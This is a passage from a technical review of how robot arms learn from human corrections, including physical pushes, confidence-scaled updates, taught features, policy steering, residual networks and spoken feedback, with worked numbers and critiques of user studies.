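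The following table applies these steps to two pushes, the first from someone who wants the mug lower and the second from the person who wants it upright. The numbers are invented, with forces in three directions ($k = 3$), $\lambda = 1$, $\nu = 3$, a step size of 0.5 and an old weight of 0.2.

| | Wants the mug lower | Wants the mug upright |
|---|---|---|
| Force applied | 10 N down, 1 N sideways | 3 N down, 10 N sideways |
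| Smallest force with the same effect on height | 10 N down | 3 N down |
| Difference in squared force | 1 | 100 |
| $\hat\beta$ | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| Probability that closeness explains the push (assumed) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Change in closeness to the table | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| New weight, ordinary rule | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| New weight, scaled by confidence | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The person who wants the mug lower loses almost nothing. For the other person, each update wrongly changes the weight by less than 0.01 instead of 0.06, so after six updates the weight is near 0.24 and the mug stays at the same height.

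Under the formula, doubling the strength of the first push, with the same slight drift, quadruples the difference in squared force and cuts $\hat\beta$ to a quarter. A hard push therefore looks less well explained than a gentle one in the same direction, even though the person may care more.

### What happened with real pushes

To test the estimator, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a seven-joint JACO arm as it carried a cup. The robot was not learning at this stage. They told each person to change one thing, either the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the cup's angle, and to intervene only once per run. The researchers then repeated the calculation on the recordings with different subsets of the features, so the same push could be explained with one subset but not with another.

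Pushes that a known feature could explain got significantly higher values of $\hat\beta$ (p = 0.0017), while the values for the rest were close to zero. The values for explicable pushes varied widely because some people push more precisely than others, so some of these pushes will look inexplicable. Inexplicable pushes still changed the features the robot knew about by non-negligible amounts, so the ordinary rule would have learned from all of them.

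A second study let the robot learn from corrections. It also had 12 participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it had grasped the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each person used both the ordinary rule and the confidence-scaled one, without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed them the desired path beforehand and, in the tasks with a missing feature, told them to correct any unwanted changes the robot introduced.

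| Measure | Feature known | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, as distance from the wanted path's features | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with confidence scaling (p = 0.001) |
| Total distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Shorter with confidence scaling (p = 0.0025) |

The second measure captures how much a weight goes back and forth, rising with one push and falling with the next. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence-scaled rule, including less need to undo corrections. The paper gives p = 0.0046 for this difference, but the F value and degrees of freedom printed beside it would give about 0.02. Participants' ratings of whether the robot had done the task as they wanted, or understood it, did not differ significantly between the rules.

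Those last ratings fit the limit the researchers stated for the method, which reduces unintended learning but doesn't find the behaviour the person wanted. At low confidence the correction in effect becomes an override, so the mug stays upright only while the person holds it there. The 2020 paper suggests that a robot working jointly with someone could instead stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low under every candidate weight.

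### When a wrong explanation fits

The method detects a misunderstood push only if the push looks inefficient, which it may not. In the demonstration experiments, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from a person. From one starting position, none of the robot's candidate objectives explained the demonstrations, and its confidence was rightly low. From another, some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect it. Confidence stayed low for people who took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence, but the laptop explanation remained the most likely.

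For pushes, the equivalent would be a person pressing down on the mug's raised side to turn it upright. The push goes straight towards the table, so $\hat\beta$ is high and the robot lowers the mug. An accidental elbow squarely on top of the arm would also produce a high $\hat\beta$.

A person's input can also seem unexplained when the robot does represent what they want. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration would lower the cup to the tabletop at once and slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually. The robot was unsure how to interpret a single demonstration of this kind, and it needed all 12 to identify the right weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell a missing feature from a poor model of how people behave, because either one makes the input look noisy.

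If $\nu$ is much too high or much too low, $\Gamma_0$ vanishes and the robot goes back to learning from every push. The researchers had no automatic way to choose $\nu$, so someone installing the robot in a new kitchen, with new features, would need to collect new calibration pushes whose purpose was already known.

### Keeping track of which weights are uncertain

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, address a different kind of uncertainty, about which effects of a correction the person intended. In their example, a person pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop, which also moves it away from a nearby table. A robot that keeps only a single best guess learns to avoid both, even if the person doesn't mind it carrying coffee over the table. Their robot also learns to avoid the laptop, but it tracks its uncertainty about the table.

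It does this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The filter keeps an average and a variance for the weights, and replaces the fixed step size with a gain $K$. With a single weight that stays constant, the equations are

$$\theta' = \theta + K\,\Delta\Phi, \qquad K = \frac{HP}{H^2P+N}, \qquad P' = (1-KH)\,P$$

$P$ is the variance of the robot's estimate of the weight, $N$ is the noise in people's corrections, and $H$ is how much the best path's feature changes when the weight changes. If $P$ and $N$ are 1 and $H$ is 0.5, the gain for the first correction is 0.4. That correction lowers the variance to 0.8, so the gain for the second is 0.33. Each correction changes the weight less as the variance falls.

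The robot can use the variance in two ways. While it is learning, it can choose a starting position or a virtual scene in which the next correction will reduce the uncertainty most. For instance, it can place the laptop where avoiding it and ignoring it lead to clearly different paths. Once nobody is available to correct it, the robot can stay away from whatever it is unsure about, and so go round the table as well as the laptop. In simulations, Losey and O'Malley found that the robot learned faster when it tracked and used the uncertainty.

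None of this helps with the tilted mug. Losey and O'Malley assume that the person and the robot know the same features. The equation for $P'$ doesn't contain the correction, so the robot can calculate its next variance before the person touches the arm. This lets it choose informative scenes, but it also means that the variance falls even when the push is about a feature the robot doesn't know. If $H$ stays at 0.5, five sideways pushes meant to straighten the mug reduce the variance on the closeness weight from 1 to 0.44, exactly as five downward pushes would.

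### Asking the person to teach the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* describes how a robot can ask for help when it detects a push it can't explain. When $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for feature traces, which are short movements from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is absent. For the mug, the person would lay it on its side and then turn it upright. For a laptop, they would start with the arm above it and move it away until they felt comfortable.

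A small neural network $\phi$ learns the feature from these traces. For any two states on the same trace, the earlier one should have the higher value, and the model allows for mistakes:

$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

One trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, yields 741 such comparisons, so ten traces give more than 7,000. The training also pushes all the starting points towards one value and all the end points towards another. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0, goes back to the push that it couldn't explain, and updates from it as usual. That push now lowers the robot's score for a tilted mug, and the planner keeps the mug upright from then on.

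In tests by researchers who knew the method, Bobu and colleagues compared it with a neural network that learned a whole objective from demonstrations. Each of the three tasks had one relevant feature missing. Learning that feature first gave an objective closer to the true one at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more states than the traces. Demonstrations have to show both what matters and how much it matters, and they rarely include the bad states where traces start.

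They then asked 12 people to teach three features each, with ten traces per feature. Because of the pandemic, participants worked in a simulator, dragging the arm with a cursor. The features they taught were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than those taught by experts (p = 0.096). Objectives built on the participants' features still beat those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But the researchers had told participants which feature to teach, whereas someone who intervenes in a kitchen has to work out what bothered them. The researchers also concede that a person may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

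The researchers also had to choose the network's inputs. When the network received both the positions and the orientation of the arm, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained each feature on one or the other. For the mug, someone would therefore have to tell the robot in advance that the missing feature concerns angles. Ten traces are also a lot to ask of a person during a 15-second trip with a cup of coffee, though the robot could keep the feature for later trips. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) separates this teaching from the task. The person first teaches each feature with its own traces, then gives demonstrations that show how to combine them.

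### Steering the learning towards likely preferences

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) argue in *StROL* that a robot using the confidence method may learn nothing from a person whose pushes are very noisy, because it ignores every push it can't explain. They change the learning rule so that more of the pushes move the weights in the right direction, instead of filtering the pushes.

They treat the estimate $\theta$ as a moving object that should come to rest at the true weights $\theta^*$. If the rule moves the estimate by $\alpha\tilde g$ after a push, the error shrinks whenever

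$$\alpha^2\lVert \tilde g \rVert^2 - 2\alpha\,(\theta^*-\theta)\cdot\tilde g < 0$$

If the objective has one weight, with a true value of 1 and an estimate of 0.2, any upward step smaller than 1.6 brings the estimate closer to the true value, and a downward step never does. Mehta and colleagues keep the ordinary update rule and add a correction term computed by a neural network. They train the network before anyone uses the robot, on simulated people who push noisily and whose preferences come from a list of likely ones. If the likely preferences are to avoid a pitcher or to ignore it, a sloppy push that falls between the two moves the estimate towards one of them.

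Twelve people taught a seven-joint Franka arm three tasks using StROL, one-at-a-time learning and the confidence method. Regret and correction time were both significantly lower with StROL (p < 0.05). With the other two methods, some participants kept correcting for a long time without success, and others gave up after a few pushes. One of the three tasks was not among the preferences used in training, yet Mehta and colleagues report consistently lower regret across tasks. In simulations that varied the list's accuracy, StROL did only about as well as the other methods when the list was wrong.

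The comparison wasn't designed to test the confidence method on the problem it was made for, because the robot had features for everything participants had to teach. A push that looked inexplicable was just clumsy, and ignoring it was a mistake. If the robot had no feature for tilt, StROL would probably do something worse than ignore the push about the mug, because its correction term would pull the weights towards some likely preference about the table. Mehta and colleagues warn that if this term is too strong, people can't teach the robot anything outside the list, so they cap it at the size of the ordinary update.

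### Richer objectives make the gap harder to see

Replacing a short list of features with a neural network makes the hypothesis space larger, but Bobu and colleagues point out that it also makes a missing objective harder to detect. With a flexible enough model, some objective will nearly always fit a single push. The robot would detect the problem only after many varied corrections that no single objective could explain together. Robots that learn verbal rules have a related problem when the right rule can't be written in the grammar their designers chose.

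Recent work on learning from corrections still needs this kind of check. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) cites the confidence estimate as its example of how to handle corrections that the robot's hypothesis space doesn't cover. Its neural networks are more flexible than a weighted sum, but the researchers still choose the input features, so a network that received the cup's position but not its angle could not learn that the person wanted the cup upright.

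## Corrections to neural-network policies and reward models

Many robots run on a neural-network policy, often one that works from camera images, and have no written list of features and weights for a correction to change. Researchers usually train the network by imitation. People carry out the task dozens or hundreds of times, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces what they did. If those people held the coffee cup half a metre above the table, the robot will too. The network may have millions of parameters, but none of them stands for height, so there is no obvious number to change when someone presses the cup down.

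Overriding a robot controlled by a neural network changes its current motion but not the network. Updating the robot means training the network on new data, adding another network that adjusts its output, or training a network to score paths and then planning with those scores. *PPGuide* (2026), a method for steering policies, similarly divides earlier work into methods that retrain the policy and methods that guide its output while it runs.

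An update's effect on new situations is also harder to predict than a new weight's. A network trained on pushes that lowered a white mug over a wooden table may or may not lower a steel flask over a glass one, depending on which details of the images it learned to rely on. The designer has to test the robot to find out.

### Steering a policy without retraining it

A diffusion policy generates a motion by starting from a random path and removing the randomness in small steps until what remains resembles the demonstrations. Different random starts can end in different motions, so the same network facing two bowls may reach for the left one now and the right one later. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, use a person's input to choose between such motions while the network stays frozen. (The studies of correction timing came from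 a different group of Wang and colleagues.)

The person can click on a spot in the camera image, sketch a path or push the arm. For a click, the software finds the corresponding point $z$ in the room and measures how far a path $\xi$ is from it on average:

$$d(\xi, z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \xi_t - z\rVert$$

$\xi_t$ is the arm's position at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. For a sketch, the software compares the two paths point by point. A push replaces the first few steps of the path, and the policy continues from where the arm ends up.

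The simplest way to use $d$ is to generate a batch of paths and follow the one with the lowest value. This works only if at least one path in the batch goes where the person wants. Guided diffusion instead adjusts the path to lower $d$ at every denoising step. This can produce motions that the policy would rarely generate unaided, but some of them may be motions that nobody demonstrated.

In a made-up example, a policy reaches for the left bowl 70 per cent of the time, for the right bowl 30 per cent, and never for the empty space between them. The person clicks just beside the right bowl, and the click alone would assign 5 per cent to the left bowl, 55 to the gap and 40 to the right bowl. Averaging the two distributions sends the arm into the gap 27.5 per cent of the time. Multiplying them and rescaling gives the right bowl 77 per cent, the left bowl 23 and the gap nothing. Guided diffusion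 behaves roughly like the average. Wang and colleagues' stochastic sampling comes closer to the product by repeating each step several times at the same noise level before moving on.

Guided diffusion and stochastic sampling were both tested in a simulated maze as ways to steer a policy toward a sketched path. The policy had learned from 4 million steps of collision-free movement, but the sketches could run through walls. Without steering, 1 per cent of the policy's paths hit a wall and their average distance from the sketch was 0.28. Guided diffusion cut the distance to 0.18 but raised collisions to 6 per cent. Stochastic sampling cut it to 0.12, and collisions stayed at 1 per cent.

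The results were less favorable on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The policy had learned from 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in the microwave and 60 of putting it in the sink. Users watched the robot begin one action and tried to switch it to another.

| Steering method | Did what the user wanted | Completed a valid action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion, from a click | 37% | 82% | 32% |
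| Stochastic sampling, from a click | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Push on the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Wang and colleagues report a tradeoff in which the more strongly the human's input determines the motion, the more often the motion fails. Pushing the arm was the most reliable way to change the robot's choice, but two thirds of the attempts at the right action that followed failed. A push can leave the arm somewhere the demonstrators never put it, and the policy has to plan from there. Under impedance control, the robot would keep its planned path, and the same push would only move the arm away from that path against a spring-like force.

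Guiding only part of the process reduced the tradeoff between following a person's choice and completing the task. When people's sketches guided a block-stacking policy through all 100 steps of noise removal, the policy went for the intended block in 86 per cent of trials but picked and placed successfully in only 15 per cent. When the guidance stopped halfway through, the figures were 83 and 84 per cent. The early steps settle the broad direction of the motion and the later ones its details, so the sketch could still determine which block to take without interfering with how the policy took it.

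Steering overrides the current action without updating the policy, so the user has to click again the next time. The experiments tested it only in the surroundings where the policy had trained, and the researchers had not yet run a formal user study. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that steering also assumes the policy can already generate a workable motion and only has trouble selecting it. If every demonstrator carried the cup high, the paths the policy generates may not include a low one.

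The repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, reduce the computation by using policies that generate a motion in a single step and searching for a random starting point that leads to an acceptable motion. *RoboPrompt* (2026) uses a separate program to turn brief human input into a rough motion, which the policy then refines. It also notes that the paths people produce when they intervene can serve as training data.

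### Learning an adjustment while the policy runs

In DAgger, a 2011 method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, a robot runs its policy, a person labels the situations it gets into with the right actions, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. In HG-DAgger, from 2019, the person takes over the controls when the robot goes wrong, and their recorded actions become the new data.

*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of having a person take over from the policy. The abrupt switch jolts an arm that is pressing against something, and the person can no longer feel what the policy was about to do. In the paper's system, the policy keeps running while the person pushes on a handle near the gripper. The arm yields like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a 10-newton push moves it about a centimetre. A button on the handle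 marks when each correction starts and ends, and the software records the policy's command and the person's adjustment separately.

The original policy stays frozen, and a much smaller network learns only an adjustment, which the software adds to the policy's command. *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) uses this arrangement, usually called residual policy learning. Its large policy plans about once a second from images and the arm's position. The small network runs 50 times a second, also receives the force on the gripper, and outputs both a shift in position and the force expected on the arm.

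A network trained only on corrections may also make corrections where none are wanted. Xu and colleagues addressed this differently in two tasks. In one, they included the stretches when the person wasn't correcting and labelled them with an adjustment of zero. In the other, they had the person hold the handle for whole episodes and labelled everything as correction, even when the push was close to zero. They also sampled the moments just after a correction began four times as often, since those show both that something was wrong and how to fix it. Sampling the moments just before a correction more often made the robot perform worse.

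Xu and colleagues tested the system on tipping books upright on a shelf and fitting a thin belt over two pulleys. Each original policy had learned from 150 demonstrations, and each method of collecting corrections added 50 episodes. The success rates below are calculated from the original rates and the changes they report.

| Version | Books | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40% | 20% |
| Retrained on all the data (average over ways of collecting corrections) | 38% | 25% |
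| Trained further on corrections only (same average) | 10% | 5% |
| Small network with force, people taking over | 55% | 40% |
| Small network with force, people pushing on the handle | 100% | 70% |

When the policy was retrained on the old demonstrations and the corrections together, the demonstrations outnumbered the corrections and the policy hardly changed. Further training on the corrections alone made its motions erratic.

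The best figures deserve some caution because each comes from 20 trials, and the researchers reported the better of two versions of the small network for each task. One version took the original policy's command as an input and the other didn't. The version with the command succeeded on 100 per cent of the books but 25 per cent of the belts, while the version without it succeeded on 75 per cent of the books and 70 per cent of the belts. Someone with a new task wouldn't know in advance which version to build.

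The book tests measured some transfer because they mixed familiar and unfamiliar books, and the robot's 100 per cent success rate means it must have handled them all. For the belt task, the researchers moved the same board to four positions. They did not test whether corrections on one task help with another. Both tasks have a clear criterion for success, so a correction that generalised too broadly would lower the score only if it made the robot fail.

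The method also worked poorly with repeated rounds of correction. When the researchers updated the small network after every ten new episodes, people had to make larger and larger corrections, and after the last update the robot failed every time. The researchers recommend collecting all the corrections on the original policy and training once. That could be hard to arrange in a kitchen, where someone may correct a robot on different days.

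### Modelling the decision to intervene

The small network's zero labels treat every stretch without a correction as a sign that no adjustment was needed. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, make the decision to intervene part of the training, so that the policy also learns from when people hold back. They assume that a person has a mental model of the robot, meaning a guess at what it will do next, and steps in if their own action would be enough of an improvement on that guess:

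$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a) = \Theta\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

$s$ is the situation, $a$ is what the person would do, $\hat\pi$ is their mental model, $Q$ is the value of an action to them, and $c$ is the effort of intervening. $\Theta$ is again the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The paper's example is a robot moving fast towards a jar at the edge of a counter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the person's own action is worth 2 and the effort is 1. If the jar is glass, the robot's expected action might be worth 0.5, and the probability that the person intervenes is 69 per cent. If the jar is plastic, the expected action might be worth 1.5, and the probability drops to 31 per cent.

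$Q$ is unknown, but if people choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, as in the push model, the difference in $Q$ between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore use a policy network's log probabilities in place of $Q$, and the same network later controls the robot. Another network represents the mental model, and they discard it after training.

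Training fits both networks to predict when the person intervened, and also fits the policy to reproduce the person's actions after that. Where the person didn't intervene, the policy learns that the robot's expected action was nearly as good as the person's own, given the effort of intervening. Earlier methods copied the robot's uninterrupted actions as demonstrations, usually with a different weight.

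In four simulated tasks, the method matched or beat five others. But the simulated people intervened according to the same formula that the method uses to interpret them, an advantage it might not have with real people. The test on a real arm is therefore more informative. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, which its initial policy couldn't do. After four rounds of three corrected attempts each, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the competing methods barely improved. In a separate study with ten people, the formula predicted interventions better than a neural network trained to classify them, and better than always guessing that nobody would intervene.

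Korkmaz and Bıyık trained and tested each robot on the same task, so they assumed any transfer to new tasks without measuring it. They also assume that people's mental models are accurate, and their formula covers only the current moment, although someone may wait to see whether the robot recovers. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, an adaptation of MILE that learns scores instead of a policy became significantly worse at inferring people's goals when their corrections were not in the training data. The adaptation differs enough from the original that this is at most weak evidence about how MILE transfers to new people.

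### Reward models without a list of features

A neural network can also replace the weighted sum of features. The robot still has an objective and a planner, but nobody has to write the features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey train a network that scores each state of the arm and its surroundings from −1 to 1. A path's score is the sum of its states' scores.

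The reward model learns from comparisons between paths. When someone corrects part of a path, the corrected part should score higher than both the part it replaced and slightly bent copies of itself, which the software generates by adding smooth random deformations. The comparisons use the same formula as those within a feature trace, with path scores in place of feature values. Full demonstrations are handled the same way, and when a person ranks two of the robot's paths, that ranking adds another comparison.

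The bent copies supply many comparisons from a single push, but they rest on the strong assumption that the person prefers the corrected motion to every copy. Someone who wanted the cup 20 centimetres lower but gave up after pressing it down 10 would prefer a copy that dips 12, yet the training marks that copy as worse.

Mehta and Losey compared their method, which uses no feature list, with coactive learning and Feature Expansive Reward Learning, using simulated people and a real arm. When the robot had all the relevant features, their method did no better on any of three tasks and did worse than both others at keeping a cup upright. With one feature missing, it had lower regret on the laptop and cup tasks (p < 0.001) but no clear advantage on the table task. With no features, it did best on all three. However, Feature Expansive Reward Learning had only four feature traces for each missing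 feature, compared with ten in its own user study.

Mehta and Losey then had 15 people teach a seven-joint arm, five per task, using this method and three others that need no features. With the new method, each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. It had the lowest average regret throughout, but its advantage over one competitor, which infers a reward by reinforcement learning, was not significant (p = 0.084). Because each person used all three kinds of teaching, we can't tell from the study how much the corrections contributed. Participants moved the goal around within a marked area, so the robot had to handle small changes of destination. Mehta and Losey did not test whether a network that had learned one task would give sensible scores on another.

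### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A network without a feature list can learn the wrong reason for a correction, just as a weighted sum can. For example, a push away from a laptop may also move the arm away from a cup beside it. Ngui and colleagues suggest that the person should sometimes correct the surroundings instead of the motion. The robot repeats the same motion in a virtual scene while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop out from under the path, the laptop must be the reason for the correction.

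A network learns a cost from these edits, as from the feature traces described earlier. The cost falls as the scene becomes more acceptable. Ngui and colleagues compared several designs.

- The network from Feature Expansive Reward Learning receives the state of the arm and the positions of the objects.
- A relational network receives, for each object, its position and distance relative to the gripper, its type, and properties such as whether it is open or hot. It scores each object separately and combines the scores with a formula close to taking the highest.
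- Two graph networks receive the positions of points on the objects and work out for themselves how the objects relate to the gripper and to one another.

The relational network can learn equally well from either kind of correction, because sliding the laptop 10 centimetres to the left puts the gripper and laptop in the same relative position as moving the gripper 10 centimetres to the right.

In their most telling experiment, they placed a harmless cup next to the laptop during teaching and then moved the laptop for the test. After corrections to the arm, every network put a high cost on the place where the laptop and cup had been, instead of on the laptop itself. A robot using such a network would avoid an empty patch of table and carry coffee over the laptop, so it would both over-generalize and under-generalize. After edits to the scene, the relational network's cost moved with the laptop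 and came close to the true cost. The graph networks learned a high-cost region that was too wide, and the older network never connected the cost with the laptop.

So how far the same lesson generalized depended on both the kind of correction and the design of the network. The test measured generalization, but only to a new position of a familiar laptop. The relational network identifies an object's type from a fixed, handwritten list, so it has no label for other types. The researchers leave learned descriptions, which would replace the list, to future work.

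In another scenario, the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Half of the arm movements used for teaching involved an open cup, and the other half involved a closed cup and expressed no preference. The older network, which receives no information about whether a cup is open, learned the same cost for both. The graph networks came close to zero error for the closed cup, and Ngui and colleagues think this suggests that these networks are better at tying a preference to an object's properties. The relational network, which had followed the laptop best, did less well here. The researchers taught this condition only by moving the arm, so they haven't tested whether swapping an open cup for a closed one in the scene would teach it better.

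They also made all the corrections themselves and scored the networks on maps of the learned cost, without a user study. People who want their laptop left alone may not think to move it in a virtual scene, and in a real kitchen they might move it just to tidy up. A robot that can't tell tidying up from teaching would learn from both.

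## Turning spoken corrections into changes of behaviour

When a person pushes a robot or changes the scene, the robot has to work out which feature the person cared about. Someone who moves a laptop out of the robot's way can make this clear by saying "keep the coffee away from the laptop". Speech lets people name the feature ("lower"), give the reason ("it's hot") or set the scope ("whenever the cup is open"). They can also say that a correction applies "just this once", which they can't convey by pushing.

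Spoken corrections have their own ambiguities. "Lower" gives no distance, whereas a push shows roughly how far to move. In an example from *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), "Stay away!" doesn't identify what to avoid when there is a traffic cone on one side and a car on the other. When people corrected a robot arm by speaking in *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023), some meant "rotate" or "tilt" from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's. From "Not like that", the robot learns only that the person objects, while a push would show that and also give a direction.

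### Words that reshape a joystick

Some wheelchair users operate a robot arm with the joystick on the chair. A joystick has two axes, while the gripper can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so simple systems make the user keep switching between pairs of movements. In LILAC, the system that Cui and colleagues built, the user's latest sentence determines what the two axes do:

$$a = B\,z$$

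Here $z$ is the joystick's position, given by two numbers, and $a$ is the gripper's next small movement, given by six. The matrix $B$, with six rows and two columns, converts $z$ into $a$. A neural network keeps recalculating $B$ from the scene and the sentence.

After the instruction "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pressing the joystick down brings the gripper close to the book. If the book then reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the user says "tilt down a little bit", and pressing left now tilts the gripper. When the book is straight, the user presses a button to remove the correction and restore the earlier controls. The correction is purely an override because it leaves the network unchanged.

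Cui and colleagues trained the network on 50 demonstrations of five desk tasks, plus corrections that took under two hours to record. They needed so little data partly because GPT-3, a language model, first sorts sentences by whether their meaning depends on the objects in the scene, as "towards the blue marker" does. For sentences that don't depend on the objects, such as "to the left", the network ignores them, so a single demonstration works for every scene.

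Twelve people, all from a university, used a real seven-joint arm to compare LILAC with the same kind of joystick control without corrections, and with a robot that imitated the demonstrations by itself. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage of the tasks, and its lead was significant (p < 0.05) for grasping the object, carrying it to its destination and completing the task. Participants also rated it significantly better on six of seven questions.

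Some participants, however, soon switched to corrections and did most of the task that way, moving the arm along one axis at a time. LILAC also interprets each sentence without the earlier ones, so it can't handle "no, the other way" or "undo that". It matches every sentence to the closest one in its training data, so it would treat "not like that" as a correction it already knows, even if that correction doesn't fit.

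### Replacing the instruction

Sometimes the robot is doing what the person asked for, but the person has changed their mind or misspoken. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Do this instead*, built a system for this case. To recognise a correction, it first looks for eleven expressions that people use when they start again, such as "actually", "sorry" and "I mean", and checks that the new sentence has a similar structure to the previous one. The structure check rules out "Wait for me to give you the block", which contains one of the expressions but corrects nothing.

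Next, the software identifies which part of the old instruction to replace. If the person says "Retrieve the block from the Alpha desk" and then "Actually, use the Beta desk", the software has labelled both desks as locations, so it replaces the first with the second and keeps the block.

The robot may already have changed something by the time the person speaks. In one demonstration, a robot arm was assembling a meal of soda, fries and chicken, and had put the soda on the plate when the operator asked for peaches, cereal and milk instead. The software keeps a list of facts about the scene, such as "the soda is on the plate", and compares it with the facts that the new goal requires. It made removing the soda its first goal, then assembled the new meal. Thierauf and colleagues point out that this works only for effects the robot can reverse, which excludes anything it has broken.

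These corrections last only for the current job unless the person is teaching the robot a routine, in which case they also change what the robot stores. Someone teaching it to fetch a block says "approach the Beta desk" and then "actually, approach the Alpha desk", and the software keeps only the corrected step. It stores the desk as a variable, so the routine works for either desk. The designers therefore decided in advance how broadly the correction applies. The software would have more difficulty determining how broadly "keep the cup low" applies, because it would have to determine whether "the cup" is also a variable.

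To test whether people interpret such corrections as the software does, Thierauf and colleagues gave 30 people 36 short instructions each and asked them to click on the object or place the speaker meant. Their choices matched the software's in 997 of 1,080 cases (92 per cent). Agreement was 95 to 99 per cent for blocks, tools and named places, but 79 per cent for pairs like "Move down" followed by "Move up instead". The software undoes the first movement before making the second, and not everyone read the instructions that way. At least seven of the 36 instructions contained no correction, so the overall figure slightly overstates agreement on corrections.

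Replacing one word may require other changes. If a person says "use the hammer on the screw" and then "actually, use the screwdriver", the robot has to turn the screw instead of hitting it. Thierauf and colleagues list this among the cases their system can't yet handle.

### Adding a cost to the planner

Replacing the instruction leaves the objective as it was, so it wouldn't bring the coffee cup down. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, use the sentence to change the objective itself. They work with costs, which the planner tries to keep low:

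$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{task}} + C_{\text{base}} + C_{\text{language}}$$

The task cost is typically the distance to the goal, and the base cost penalises collisions and movements beyond the joints' limits. The language cost is a map that gives every position on the table a value. A neural network produces it from the sentence and an overhead picture of the table. For "stay away from the bottle", the cost is highest at the bottle and falls with distance.

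Suppose a robot's planner gives the route over a laptop a penalty of 10 and the route around it a penalty of 12, so it moves the cup over the laptop. If the correction "stay away from the laptop" adds 5 to the first penalty and 1 to the second, the totals become 15 and 13, and the planner chooses the route around it.

The network also produces a mask that marks where the map applies and determines how long the correction lasts. If the mask covers the whole table, the software treats the sentence as a constraint, such as "go slower" or "stay away from the bottle", and keeps it in the objective along with any earlier constraints. If it covers only a narrow path, the software treats the sentence as a hint, such as "go to the left of the bleach", and the planner drops its original goal until the arm reaches that spot. Sharma and colleagues call the constraints permanent, but their algorithm starts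 with an empty list of constraints, so a constraint would last only until the task is done.

Their main results come from hints. The planner improves its route step by step, so it can get stuck behind an obstacle, and it failed this way in 6.4 per cent of the simulated tasks. With one spoken correction, the robot completed 81 per cent of these failed tasks, and with two it completed 93 per cent. Across all tasks, the success rate rose from 94 per cent to 98 and then 99. These results show that spoken corrections can help a robot get past an obstacle, but they don't measure how well the system learns people's preferences.

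A separate test measured how well the robot followed constraints given in single sentences. It succeeded on 95 per cent of requests to stay away from something and on all requests to go faster or slower. It was much less reliable when the sentence was its only information about where to go, succeeding 45 per cent of the time for "left of" an object and 20 per cent for "behind". Long routes were the hardest, with success for "right of" falling from 92 per cent on short routes to 17 per cent on long ones.

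Sharma and colleagues trained the network on simulated scenes, each containing two of the same four objects, with sentences generated from templates. On a real arm, it handled 17 of 20 new wordings but only 4 of 10 objects it had never seen. When two objects of the same type were on the table, it drew a path to each of them. The failures with new objects reflect the system's age, since it relied on a 2022 network trained on four household products. With any network, though, the same sentence can apply in many scenes because the robot works out a new cost map each time, while a recorded push fits only the scene in which someone made it.

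### Speech that retrains the policy

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses each spoken correction twice, first as an override during the task and later as training data. The robot is controlled by two neural-network policies. Every four seconds, the high-level policy uses recent camera images to choose a short command, such as "pick up the sponge". The low-level policy turns the command and the images into movements of the robot's two arms.

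If the person says "stop" and then "move a bit to the left", their command replaces the high-level policy's command, and the low-level policy carries it out. Afterwards, the software trains the high-level policy on the original data and all the recorded corrections, including the two seconds before each one to allow for the person's reaction time. It leaves the low-level policy unchanged. The method is like HG-DAgger, except that people correct the robot with sentences instead of taking over the controls.

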